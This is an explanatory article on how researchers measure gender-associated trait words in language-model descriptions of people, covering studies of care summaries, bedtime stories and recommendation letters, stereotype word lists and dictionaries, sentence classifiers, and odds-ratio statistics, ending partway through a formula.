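# Gender-associated adjectives in language-model descriptions of people

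## Trait words, gender stereotypes and how language models describe people

People use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to describe people in biographies, references, case notes and stories. The adjectives in these texts often vary with the gender of the person described. Computer scientists and psychologists have measured this variation in many ways, from asking a model for a list of adjectives to counting words across thousands of letters.

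In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used notes that social workers in London had written about older people. He made a gender-swapped copy of each note and had several models summarize both versions. Gemma, a Google model, described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same note was about a woman, Gemma's summary was "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

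The notes contained identical facts for the man and the woman, so they cannot explain the difference between the summaries. The man's summary lists his problems, while the woman's replaces that list with a judgement of her character. The judgement is flattering, but a care manager deciding whom to visit first might well read "independent" as a reason to visit her later. Across all the summaries, Gemma's output contained "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, and "complex" 105 times for women and 167 times for men. Llama 3, a model from Meta, showed no significant gender difference on the same records.

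A trait word is an adjective or short phrase that describes what a person is like, such as "independent", "warm", "ambitious" or "petite". The titles and pronouns are the gender cue, which is whatever indicates a person's gender to the model. In other cases, the cue may be a first name or an explicit label such as "a non-binary person". Comparing trait words across many descriptions can reveal patterns that no single description shows. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) reports the adjectives that a model suggested for job candidates. The model gave relational and emotional words, such as "empathetic" and "supportive", to 27 women and 11 men, and words for leadership and influence, such as "persuasive" and "ambitious", to 25 men and 13 women.

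### Stereotypes and their vocabulary

*Mapping gender stereotypes* defines a stereotype, roughly, as an overgeneralised and rigid belief about what members of a group are like. Researchers on language models often add a condition. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), a study of descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reserves the term for traits that earlier research has tied to a group in ways that reinforce an existing social hierarchy. On that definition, a word count alone cannot show that a word is stereotypical, because that judgement also requires outside knowledge of what people believe.

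Psychologists have studied gender stereotypes for decades, largely by asking people to rate men and women on lists of adjectives. Two clusters dominate the answers. People apply agentic words, which describe assertiveness, initiative, leadership and independence, more to men, and communal words, which describe kindness, helpfulness, cooperation and concern for others, more to women. *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) follows social role theory in tracing this split to the division of labour. On this account, women have done more of the caring and service work and men more of the competitive work, and observers infer people's character from the roles they fill.

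The same two vocabularies appear when a model writes to someone rather than about them. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked Llama 3.3 for a message inviting a sibling to learn a language together. The message to a brother offered "a game-changer for our careers" and a new skill, while the one to a sister offered quality time and an exciting journey.

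Warmth and competence are a second pair of terms, from research on how people judge strangers and groups. *The neural representation of stereotype content* describes warmth as whether a person has good intentions, and competence as whether the person has the means to reach their goals. Warmth covers sociability and morality, and competence covers ability and assertiveness. Many authors treat "communal" and "warm" as near synonyms, and likewise "agentic" and "competent".

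Word lists that merge ability with assertiveness lose information about gender, because opinions about the two have changed differently. *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) pooled 16 US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. Over that period, the belief that women are the more communal sex ("affectionate", "emotional") grew, while the belief that men are the more agentic one ("ambitious", "courageous") held steady. A growing share of people saw no difference in competence ("intelligent", "creative"). Hentschel and colleagues found further distinctions among 628 US raters. Female raters saw women as less assertive than men but as equally independent and equally able to lead, while male raters generally saw women as less agentic. A model that used "intelligent" equally often for both sexes and "assertive" less often for women would therefore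 match current American opinion fairly closely, but a word list that merged the two traits would partly hide this pattern.

The concept of markedness comes from linguistics. English, for example, marks a plural noun with an -s and leaves the singular unmarked. Cheng and colleagues credit the linguist Linda Waugh with extending the idea to gender in 1982, with "man" as the unstated default and every other gender labelled. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) gives the example of "politician" and "female politician". Markedness is one reason a description of a man can look neutral while a description of a woman or a non-binary person is full of words about gender.

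### How a model produces a description

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. The word "independent" may be somewhat more probable after "Mrs Smith is" than after "Mr Smith is", and a gender cue alters a description through many such shifts.

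The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, using enormous quantities of web pages and books. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and behaves acceptably. Public chatbots are instruction-tuned, so their descriptions of people reflect both the original text and the later training, which can weaken an association or add a new one.

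Language models choose words partly at random, so a single output can't show whether a model describes women and men differently. For example, a model might use "caring" in 30% of its descriptions of women and 20% of its descriptions of men. If a researcher generates one description of each, there is a 24% chance that only the woman's contains the word, a 14% chance that only the man's does, and a 62% chance that both or neither do.

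Cheng and colleagues therefore generated 90 descriptions of each group with each model, but even several hundred may be too few to detect a small effect. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories for daughters and for sons in five rounds, with up to 420 stories per gender from each model in each round. In the stories from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agentic words ranged from about 2% rarer for sons to about 3% more common, so a single round could have shown a difference in either direction. Communal words were rarer for sons in all five rounds.

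### Gender in human-written text

A model that learns to predict human text will pick up the associations in it. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) measured those associations in 3.5 million digitised books containing about 11 billion words. A parser, a program that works out grammatical relations, had already linked adjectives to the nouns they describe. The researchers extracted about 37 million pairs of an adjective and a gendered noun, such as "king" or "queen". Male nouns appeared about 63 million times and female nouns about 30 million, so raw counts of adjectives would have been misleading.

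They fitted a statistical model in which the choice of adjective depends on the noun and on the sentiment, whether positive, negative or neutral. The probability of adjective *v*, given noun *n* and sentiment *s*, is proportional to

exp( m(*v*) + f(*n*) · η(*v*, *s*) )

Here m(*v*) reflects how common the adjective is in general, and f(*n*) records the noun's word family (king and queen share one), its gender, and whether it is singular or plural. The term η measures how much each of these features raises the adjective's probability. Because word family and gender are separate features, the model can link "royal" to both kings and queens without affecting the gender score. Nobody had labelled the books for sentiment, so the model treats it as a latent, or unobserved, variable and sums over its three possible values. An existing sentiment dictionary keeps the model's estimates close to ordinary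 usage. The gender part of η then ranks the adjectives for each gender.

The top positive adjectives for women included "beautiful", "lovely", "chaste" and "fertile", while those for men included "just", "righteous", "rational" and "brave". Hoyle and colleagues then sorted the 200 highest-ranked adjectives for each gender and sentiment into 13 categories of meaning. Positive adjectives for women more often concerned the body, and those for men more often concerned behaviour. A permutation test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that arise when gender labels are assigned at random, confirmed these differences. Overall sentiment hardly differed, except that men got more neutral adjectives, so scoring descriptions only as favourable or unfavourable would have missed nearly all of these differences.

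The rankings also partly match people's gender stereotypes. They correlated at 0.59 with stereotype labels that a 1975 study gave to 63 adjectives, and at 0.33 with ratings of a set of 300. Some of the mismatch comes from reporting bias, writers' tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what they take for granted. For example, writers call only men "effeminate" in these books, although people judge the word to be highly feminine. The study also pools all years and genres, which may help explain why "chaste" and "righteous" rank so high.

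Web text is closer to what current models learn from. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used word embeddings to analyse a web crawl of over 630 billion words. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers that lie close together for words used in similar contexts. General words such as "person" and "humanity" lay closer to words for men than to words for women. Words for men were about equally close to male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped traits, whereas words for women were closer to female-stereotyped traits. This difference for women only just reached statistical significance in two sets of traits, but it was stronger in a parallel test with verbs. Markedness would predict this pattern, since it implies that men are described as people with any sort of character, while women are described specifically as women.

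*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) compared the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models with human ratings of how concrete each one is. More masculine terms tended to be more abstract. The correlation between masculinity and concreteness was weak, averaging −0.17 and accounting for about 3% of the variation, but it was negative in all 12 models. This is consistent with the contrast between bodies and conduct in the books.

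### When a difference is a stereotype

Some gendered words are harmless. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of "pregnant", which almost always describes women because women bear children. They contrast it with "brilliant", which describes female professors less often than male ones. A frequency count would flag both words, but they differ in whether a fact about the people described explains the gap.

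Researchers can isolate the effect of gender by holding the other facts constant and changing only the gender. Rickman did this, and discarded any note that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence because changing the pronouns would have described a different situation. In other studies, the prompt gives no facts beyond the gender, so the model can draw only on its learned associations. Parents showed a similar pattern in a 1974 study by Jeffrey Rubin and colleagues, which Hoyle and colleagues cite. Within a day of the birth, parents described daughters as "beautiful", "pretty" and "cute" far more often than sons, before the babies had done anything to prompt those words.

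Compliments can also be stereotypes, which Stańczak and Augenstein discuss under benevolent sexism. Calling women "attractive", for example, can work against them if the word is used in place of "professional". They class such effects as representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed, as distinct from allocational harm, which is the denial of a job, loan or service. One text can cause both. Gemma's summary describes Mrs Smith more positively than the record warrants, and if a care manager relies on it, Mrs Smith may wait longer for help.

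### What a study has to settle

Measuring these differences requires deciding how to elicit trait words, how to classify them, and how to test whether a difference between genders is more than chance. In the bedtime-story study, Muthukumarana and colleagues used pairs of prompts that were identical apart from the child's gender. This isolates the effect of the gender cue, but a story for a daughter need not be about a girl, and the counts included every character. They then compared word rates within matched sets of stories, 62,711 in all. Agentic words were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons and communal words 6.7% less frequent, with confidence intervals that were far from zero.

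The study's weak point was how it classified language. The team matched words against ready-made dictionaries, then asked three people to read 50 pairs of stories and judge which story in each pair was more agentic and which was more communal. The dictionary counts correlated with the readers' judgements at 0.67 for communal language but only 0.25 for agentic language, which is too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The 8.5% is therefore good evidence about vocabulary but much weaker evidence that the characters in the sons' stories are bolder.

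## Word lists and coding schemes for classifying trait words

In the bedtime-story study, dictionary counts agreed poorly with readers' judgements of agentic language. These dictionaries, or lexicons, are fixed lists of words sorted into categories. A program counts the words in a text that match the list, so the same text always gets the same score, and the method works as well on 60,000 stories as on ten. But most of the lists that researchers now apply to language models were developed for other purposes, such as personality tests or studies of job advertisements, and this partly explains the poor agreement.

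### Words that people sorted by gender

The Adjective Check List consists of 300 adjectives that describe personality. In 1975, 50 male and 50 female college students judged which ones fitted men and which fitted women. At least 75% of each sex agreed on 33 male and 30 female adjectives. Lowering the threshold to 60% gave 98 male and 83 female adjectives, so the number counted as stereotypes depends on the threshold chosen. Hoyle and colleagues used the 63 adjectives that met the 75% threshold to check their rankings from books.

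Williams, Satterwhite and Best (1999), in *Pancultural Gender Stereotypes Revisited*, describe how the method spread to 25 countries. In each, about 100 university students decided whether people in their culture linked an adjective more with men, more with women, or equally with both. The score of an adjective is

M% = 100 × (judges choosing men) / (judges choosing men + judges choosing women)

A word counts as male if it scores 67 or above and as female if it scores 33 or below. At either cutoff, one gender got about twice as many votes as the other. When scores were averaged over all countries, 79 adjectives counted as male and 56 as female. "Adventurous" scored 93 and "independent" 84, while "affectionate" scored 10 and "emotional" 12.

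The formula leaves out judges who saw no difference. If 90 of 100 judges answer "equally", seven answer "men" and three answer "women", the word scores 70 and goes on the male list. As Williams and colleagues point out, the score also doesn't measure how often people use the word. Translation could introduce further errors, since the data cover 14 languages besides English. To support the translations, Williams and colleagues mainly cite favourability ratings of the adjectives in seven other languages, which correlated at 0.81 to 0.89 with American ratings. This is good evidence for the translations as a whole, but individual words may still have shifted in meaning.

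The psychologist Sandra Bem instead asked people how desirable traits were. Earlier tests had placed masculinity and femininity at opposite ends of one scale. In *Two Traditions*, Wood and Eagly (2015) recount a 1973 critique by Constantinople, which found that the items in such tests often measured several things at once and that different tests correlated only weakly. In *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny*, Bem (1974) therefore built separate scales for masculinity and femininity.

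Bem and several students first collected about 200 traits that seemed to them positive and either masculine or feminine in tone, plus 200 that seemed neutral. One hundred Stanford undergraduates, half of them women, then rated how desirable each trait was in American society on a scale from 1 to 7. Each judge rated the traits either "for a man" or "for a woman". A trait qualified as masculine only if both male and female judges, in each of two samples, rated it significantly more desirable for a man than for a woman. Feminine traits had to be rated significantly more desirable for a woman by the same groups. From the traits that qualified, Bem chose 20 masculine and 20 feminine items, then added 20 neutral ones.

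The resulting inventory works well for self-ratings. When students rated themselves, their answers to the items within each gender scale were consistent (reliability 0.80 to 0.86), and scores taken four weeks apart correlated at 0.90. Masculinity and femininity scores were almost uncorrelated, so one person could score high on both. Because these figures come from self-ratings, they don't show that the 60 items can classify a text somebody else wrote.

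Some of the inventory's items also don't fit well into the later categories of agentic and communal words. The masculine items include "analytical" and "athletic", which don't describe assertiveness or leadership, and the feminine items include "gullible" and "childlike", which don't describe kindness. "Helpful", "friendly" and "tactful" are neutral items because the judges in 1972 found them no more desirable in a woman than in a man. A researcher who uses the feminine items as a list of communal words will therefore miss these common ones.

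### Lists for letters and job advertisements

Research on recommendation letters produced shorter lists with a narrower purpose. In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) compared agentic and communal characteristics in letters for academic jobs. The communal characteristics included helping others and accepting direction from them. Their second study linked communal characteristics to worse hiring decisions, which gives the categories some validity outside the word list. However, accepting direction fits oddly with kindness and may account for part of that link.

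Other researchers studying recommendation letters added categories for "standout" words, such as "superb" and "outstanding", and "grindstone" words, such as "hardworking". Grindstone words can suggest effort rather than talent, but a lexicon of praise would put both types in one category.

The usual tool for job advertisements is a list that Gaucher and colleagues published in 2011. Soundararajan and Delany, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models Through Text Generation*, describe it as 42 masculine and 40 feminine words, hand-picked and reduced to stems so that one entry matches related adjectives, verbs and nouns. They contrast it with a 2020 lexicon by Cryan and colleagues, who took adjectives from Wikipedia, had crowd workers score the most common ones for gender, and trained a model to predict scores for the rest. The published file included words that were not adjectives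 and lacked some common words from the original paper. After cleaning, it held 1,845 masculine and 1,675 feminine adjectives. It covers far more words than Gaucher's list, but many of its scores came from a model rather than from people.

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, assembled nine word categories to analyze letters written by ChatGPT: Ability, Standout, Leadership, Masculine, Feminine, Agentic, Communal, Professional and Personal. They grouped related words to raise the counts, because one of their experiments produced only 120 letters, too few for reliable statistics on individual adjectives.

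The nine categories overlap too much to serve as independent tests. Nine of the ten Agentic entries also appear under Masculine, and "kind" and "warm" appear under both Communal and Feminine. A gender difference in "confident" will therefore be counted twice. The Feminine list also includes "flatterable", which modern writers hardly use. It is one of Bem's 20 feminine items and was probably copied from one list to the next.

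Spelling details in the printed lists also affect which words a program matches. An asterisk marks a stem that can take any ending, as in "ambitio*". "Aggress", "assert" and "help" have no asterisk, so a program that followed the lists literally would miss "aggressive", "assertive" and "helpful". If the program treated every entry as a stem, the Communal entry "tact" would also match "tactical". The Masculine stem "compet*" matches both "competitive" and "competent", which merges assertiveness with ability, and the misspelt "implusive*" does not match "impulsive".

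### LIWC-2022

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a commercial word-counting program that many psychologists use. In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) used the 2022 version to analyse letters written by ChatGPT. That version has over 100 dictionaries, for categories such as achievement, social behaviour and positive emotion, and reports the percentage of a text's words that fall in each category. The developers validated the dictionaries psychometrically as measures of general psychological content, but none of the standard categories Kaplan and colleagues selected is a list of agentic or communal trait words.

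They therefore added six lists of their own. The agentic and communal lists came from a systematic review of gender bias in letters for medical residencies. Two more came from published advice to letter writers on words to include ("successful", "intellectual") and to avoid ("hardworking", "helpful"), and the last two combined these sources. Because the lists come from research on human letters, a match shows that a chatbot's wording resembles a pattern found in that research, but not whether readers think less of the candidate.

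The classification of a trait word can depend on the source. Kaplan and colleagues list "conscientious" as communal, but it is neutral in Bem's inventory. In the 25-country data, adjectives linked with men scored higher on the personality factor of conscientiousness than adjectives linked with women (3.43 against 2.89 on a five-point scale).

LIWC also computes summary scores, whose names can be misleading. "Clout" is supposed to reflect status and power, which sounds agentic, but its formula adds social words and words such as "we" and "you", then subtracts "I", swear words, negations and words that draw distinctions. A letter full of warm remarks about teamwork can therefore score high, and Kaplan and colleagues predicted more clout in letters for women. Another summary score, emotional tone, was useless for comparing these letters because nearly every one scored 0.99, at the top of the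 scale.

### Stereotype dictionaries and their coverage

An agentic–communal list can detect only agentic and communal words. Its coverage is the share of elicited words that it can classify. The best measurement of coverage comes from *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), which used dictionaries that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske published in 2021.

Those dictionaries hold more than 15,700 terms. Researchers built them from seed words suggested by theories of stereotyping, then expanded the lists automatically with WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. There are separate dictionaries for the components of warmth and competence, such as sociability and ability, and for other topics such as status, emotion, health and appearance.

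Nicolas and Caliskan studied how three language models describe 87 social categories in the United States, including women, men, nurses, immigrants and the rich. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo (then the free version of ChatGPT), Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and the base version of Llama 3 8B. To avoid depending on one label per category, the researchers used 1,366 terms, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for the rich. They asked each model for 50 single-word characteristics that most Americans would think describe the group, and set the temperature to 0 where possible. The models often returned fewer than 50 words. For the category "Black", ChatGPT returned only warnings, so the researchers dropped that category from its results.

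| Model | Words the full set of dictionaries classified | Words that warmth and competence classified |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 93.5% | about 54% |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 94.3% | 63% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 88.4% | about 54% |

A study that looks only at warmth and competence would thus discard between a third and a half of what these models produced. The words that even the full set missed were mostly idiosyncratic words or non-traits such as names.

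High coverage partly reflects the dictionary's size, since 15,700 terms will match many words whether or not the categories make sense. The team therefore also clustered ChatGPT's 5,871 unique responses using embeddings, without predefined categories. The statistical criteria favoured either two clusters or 59, and the researchers chose 59 to preserve detail. Most clusters resembled the dictionary dimensions, such as religion, wealth and negative emotion. Two captured only spelling patterns, such as words starting with "un", and nine had mixed content. These results are reasonable support for the categories, although people still had to choose the number of clusters and name them.

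*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) provides a separate test of whether the dictionaries put words in the right category. Deas and McKeown took 131 warmth traits and 104 competence traits from the dictionaries and had three newer models write messages from imaginary users with those traits. Four annotators, all researchers in language technology, then compared pairs of messages that differed in one trait. Their choices matched the dictionary's labels with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. The competence figure may be lower because the models were bad at writing incompetent messages, not because the labels are wrong.

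The coverage figures come from lists of single words describing 87 groups, and all three models are now old. Prose also describes character through metaphors, idioms and clauses that contain no listed adjective, so coverage of a biography or letter could be much lower.

### Prevalence, direction and valence

Researchers can use a dictionary to measure the same word in three ways, and much confusion in this literature comes from conflating them. Prevalence is how often descriptions mention a dimension, so "friendly" and "unfriendly" both count towards the prevalence of sociability. Direction is whether the word is high or low on the dimension, so "friendly" scores +1 and "unfriendly" −1. Valence is how good or bad the word sounds, from −1 to +1. "Aggressive", for example, is high in assertiveness but has negative valence.

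Nicolas and Caliskan reported all three for 14 dimensions, with these averages for ChatGPT:

| Dimension | Prevalence | Direction | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 20.9% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Assertiveness | 19.9% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Morality | 17.0% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Sociability | 12.5% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs (high = conservative or religious) | 10.2% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Status | 9.4% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
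| Appearance | 6.6% | not scored | 0.25 |
| Emotion | 5.0% | not scored | 0.27 |
| Health | 3.6% | −0.40 | 0.18 |
| Occupation | 3.5% | not scored | 0.14 |
| Other (such as family and arts) | 3.4% | not scored | 0.19 |
| Deviance (high = unusual) | 2.5% | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Social groups | 2.2% | not scored | 0.08 |
| Geography | 2.0% | not scored | 0.11 |

The prevalence column adds up to more than 100% because one word can belong to several dimensions. Assertiveness and ability words were almost equally common and similar in direction, but assertiveness words sounded less favourable. Health words mostly indicated poor health, yet their average valence was slightly positive. In comparable data from people, health words were negative in both direction and valence.

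For gender, prevalence (how often the words concern a trait) matters most. ChatGPT used words about sociability more often for women than for men, and words about assertiveness more often for men. The direction of the sociability words, meaning whether they described someone as sociable or unsociable, was similar for both. An audit that measured only how sociable or favourable the words were could have found the two descriptions equivalent. People show the same pattern with jobs. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when they describe them freely, they talk mostly about warmth for nurses and competence for doctors.

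Averaged over all dimensions, valence was clearly positive for the two instruction-tuned models (0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral) and indistinguishable from zero for the Llama 3 base model. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that later training made the chatbots more complimentary. Prevalence varied much less between the models, and in all three it correlated above 0.93 with prevalence in human answers.

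The extra dimensions also add information beyond valence (favourability). The researchers asked each model to rate how American society views each group on a scale from 1 to 5. The valence of ChatGPT's words explained 24% of the variation in its ratings, and adding the dictionary dimensions raised this to 53%. The gain was smaller for Mixtral (28% to 43%) and Llama 3 (29% to 34%).

The number of words a researcher requests also affects how common a trait category appears to be. Sociability accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT's first words for a group and 17.5% of its fiftieth words. A study that asks for three adjectives will find a smaller share of sociability words than one that asks for 50, so their results aren't directly comparable.

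### Classifying whole sentences

Much agentic language contains no agentic adjectives. "She took over the failing branch and doubled its sales" describes initiative, but a search for listed trait words would find nothing in it. Some researchers therefore train a model, called a classifier, to label whole sentences. Training requires thousands of labelled examples, and language models have written most of them so far.

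To classify their letters, Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite short biographies from the web, each in an agentic and a communal version. They used about 600 of the resulting texts to train and test BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification. It correctly labelled about 90% of the texts held out for testing, but there were only about 60 of these, a tenth of the data.

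*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) built a larger set from single sentences in Wikipedia biographies. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each sentence twice, once to sound "achievement-oriented" and once to sound "social or service-oriented". Two native English speakers then labelled every paraphrase as agentic, communal or neutral, and were free to depart from the intended label. The final label was a majority vote among the two annotators and the intended label, and a third annotator settled the few cases with no majority. Removing ambiguous sentences left 3,724. Agreement was high, at a kappa of 0.90, though this is partly because GPT-3.5 was prompted to make the sentences one-sided.

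On 373 held-out sentences, a new BERT classifier reached 91.69% accuracy. The classifier from the letter study reached 66.49%, so its 90% accuracy on rewritten biographies did not hold for single sentences. Matching words against published agentic and communal lists reached 46.65%, worse than guessing.

That last figure, 46.65%, is the accuracy a program would get by labeling every sentence communal, since 174 of the 373 test sentences were communal. The other accuracy measures that Wan and Chang report for word matching are also identical to what such a program would get. Most likely the lists matched almost nothing and the word-matching program defaulted to "communal". If so, the result is evidence of very low coverage, and we can infer little from it about whether a listed word, once found, indicates the right category.

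The new classifier's test sentences came from the same model and instructions as its training sentences, so its 91.69% accuracy may overstate how well it classifies human prose. Its definition of agentic language centres on achievement, which makes it broader than the usual one. Its training data contain no neutral sentences, so it has to label a sentence like "She was born in Leeds" as either agentic or communal.

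Wan and Chang score a text by subtracting its percentage of communal sentences from its percentage of agentic ones. Since the two percentages always add up to 100, this doubles any difference between two groups' agentic percentages. In human-written biographies, for example, 68.87% of sentences about men and 63.81% of those about women were agentic. The gap is 5.06 percentage points, but 10.12 on their measure.

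Soundararajan and Delany labelled sentences without annotators. They asked models to describe a man or a woman with a given adjective, and labelled the sentence stereotypical if the adjective's gender in the lexicon matched the person's. BERT classifiers predicted these labels correctly 61% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the labels themselves were wrong. For example, when asked to describe a man as "pretty", Llama 2 13B wrote about a "handsome man", so a stereotypical sentence was labelled counter-stereotypical.

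### One description under three schemes

The table classifies the seven trait words in this invented description: "Elena is a petite, warm woman who is always helpful. She is tactful in meetings and never aggressive. Her colleagues call her analytical and friendly." Every entry in the lists of Wan and colleagues is treated as a stem, and the words are assigned to the stereotype dimensions by hand, according to their definitions.

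| Trait word | Agentic and communal lists (Wan and colleagues) | Sex-role inventory (Bem) | Stereotype dimensions (Nicolas and Caliskan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| petite | no match | no match | appearance |
| warm | communal | feminine | sociability |
| helpful | communal | neutral | sociability |
| tactful | communal | neutral | sociability |
| aggressive | agentic | masculine | assertiveness |
| analytical | no match | masculine | ability |
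| friendly | no match | neutral | sociability |
| **Verdict** | communal, 3 to 1 | masculine, 2 to 1 | mainly sociability, 4 of 7 |

Elena is communal on the first scheme and masculine on the second. Even the lists within one study disagree. Wan and colleagues' Masculine and Feminine lists match "aggressive", "analytical" and "warm", which gives 2 to 1 for masculine, while their Agentic and Communal lists give the reverse. A reader using Wan and Chang's sentence definitions would probably call the first two sentences communal and hesitate over the third, which combines an intellectual trait with a social one. Wan and Chang's classifier lacks the "neutral" option that their annotators had.

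None of these classifications is wrong by its scheme's own rules. But if one study reports that a model describes women as communal and another reports no gender difference, the disagreement may come from the word lists as easily as from the models.

### Context, negation and appearance

All three schemes count "aggressive" even though Elena is described as "never aggressive". If that word is excluded, the communal verdict becomes 3 to 0, and Bem's inventory gives a tie. Negation distorts measures of direction more than measures of prevalence. "Not friendly" is still a remark about sociability, so a count of sociability words remains correct, but a direction score wrongly treats it as praise. This problem rarely arises when a model lists single words, because "unfriendly" has its own dictionary entry, but it can occur in any sentence of a letter or story.

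Other words belong in different categories depending on context. In Gemma's summary of the care record, "independent" meant that an old woman could look after herself at home, but an agentic list would score it the same as "independent" in a profile of a company founder. A sample letter from Wan and colleagues calls an actress "a compassionate and socially conscious individual". Their lists count "compassionate" as feminine and "individual" as masculine, although "individual" here just means "person". The entry "research" counts towards Ability, so a letter for a research post gets a higher Ability score by naming the job. Such errors distort the comparison between genders if they are more common for one than the other, for instance if a model more often calls women "individuals".

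Appearance words are the largest gap in agentic–communal lists. These lists leave out "petite", "beautiful" and "muscular" because they describe neither assertiveness nor kindness, so a model could describe every woman by her looks without affecting its score. "Stunning" was among the ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, but none of Wan and colleagues' nine lists includes it. The omission matters because, in the books that Hoyle and colleagues analysed, the clearest difference among positive adjectives was that those for women more often described their bodies, while those for men more often described their behaviour.

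Older and broader instruments handle appearance better. "Attractive" and "sexy" both score 14 in the 25-country data, which makes them more strongly associated with women than "submissive". Cryan's lexicon codes "handsome" as masculine and "pretty" as feminine, but it puts looks and character on a single gender scale, so a feminine score could reflect either. The stereotype dictionaries give appearance its own dimension, with subdivisions for attractiveness, clothing and body. Nicolas and Caliskan's main analysis uses only the overall dimension and assigns it no direction, so "petite" and "muscular" count the same. A model that called every woman "petite" and every man "muscular" would show no gender difference in the prevalence of appearance words.

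## Statistics that turn word counts into a gender association

Researchers also compare individual words to catch differences that word categories hide. They extract the adjectives from a set of texts, count them for each gender, and decide how large a difference must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Extracting adjectives

Researchers often start with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, adjective, verb or other part of speech. Wan and colleagues used the software library spaCy to extract every noun and adjective from 6,028 letters by ChatGPT and 4,228 by Alpaca, a smaller model from Stanford. The tagger made some obvious mistakes. The resulting lists of the most gendered words include "multi" and "non" as adjectives and "up" and "none" as nouns. "Multi" and "non" are probably fragments of hyphenated words such as "multi-talented".

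Correctly tagged adjectives can also be irrelevant. "Weekly" was among the ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, and "orange" among the ten most typical of Alpaca's letters for men, but neither describes anyone's character. A tagger doesn't show which noun an adjective describes, so "her weekly column" counts as much as "her warm manner". The parser that Hoyle and colleagues used on books avoids this problem by linking each adjective to its noun. Rickman instead reduced each word to its dictionary form, dropped any that an English dictionary lacked, and counted all the rest except very common words such as "the". The dictionary check removes many fragments but keeps "weekly".

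### The odds ratio

Wan and colleagues ranked their words by odds ratio. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other adjectives in the same texts, and the ratio compares the two genders:

odds ratio = [ *y*(women) / (*n*(women) − *y*(women)) ] / [ *y*(men) / (*n*(men) − *y*(men)) ]

Here *y* is the word's count and *n* is the total number of adjectives. If "warm" appeared 40 times in 10,000 adjectives about women and 20 times in 10,000 about men, the odds would be 40 to 9,960 and 20 to 9,980, and the odds ratio would be about 2.0. Wan and colleagues put the men's odds in the numerator, which would give about 0.5. The logarithms of the two ratios are equal in size and opposite in sign.

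The odds ratio does not reflect how much evidence it is based on. If "stunning" appears three times for women and never for men, its odds ratio is infinite. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), a study of climate messages aimed at women and men, adds one. Its example is "driven", which appears 25 times among 500 adjectives for men and 10 times among 600 for women. The formula gives (26/476) / (11/591), which is 2.93, although the paper prints 2.47. Adding one lowers the ratio for "stunning" from infinity to 4.0, but that is still twice the ratio for "warm", even though "stunning" appears only three times.

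A ranking by odds ratio therefore tends to put rare words at the top, which probably explains "orange" and "weekly". Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, used US Senate speeches about abortion to demonstrate the problem. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which reflects how the parties argue about abortion, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4. Among words that only one party used, "bankruptcy" headed the Democratic list, apparently because of a single amendment about fines for clinic protesters.

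Some simple fixes don't help much. If researchers exclude words below a minimum count, words just above that minimum fill the top of the list. If they instead rank words by the difference in proportions, very common words such as "to" and "the" come out on top, because their proportions vary most in absolute terms. Deleting common words by hand can remove meaningful ones, such as "her", which Monroe and colleagues note is hard to avoid when stating the Democratic position on abortion.

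### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues' solution was to estimate the uncertainty of each word's log-odds ratio and pull poorly supported estimates towards zero. They use a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution that expresses the word proportions one expects before seeing the data. It works like adding imaginary text to both groups. The prior is "informative" when the words in that text have realistic frequencies, so that "the" is far more common than "nuclear".

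With α imaginary occurrences of the word and α₀ imaginary words in total, the estimate is

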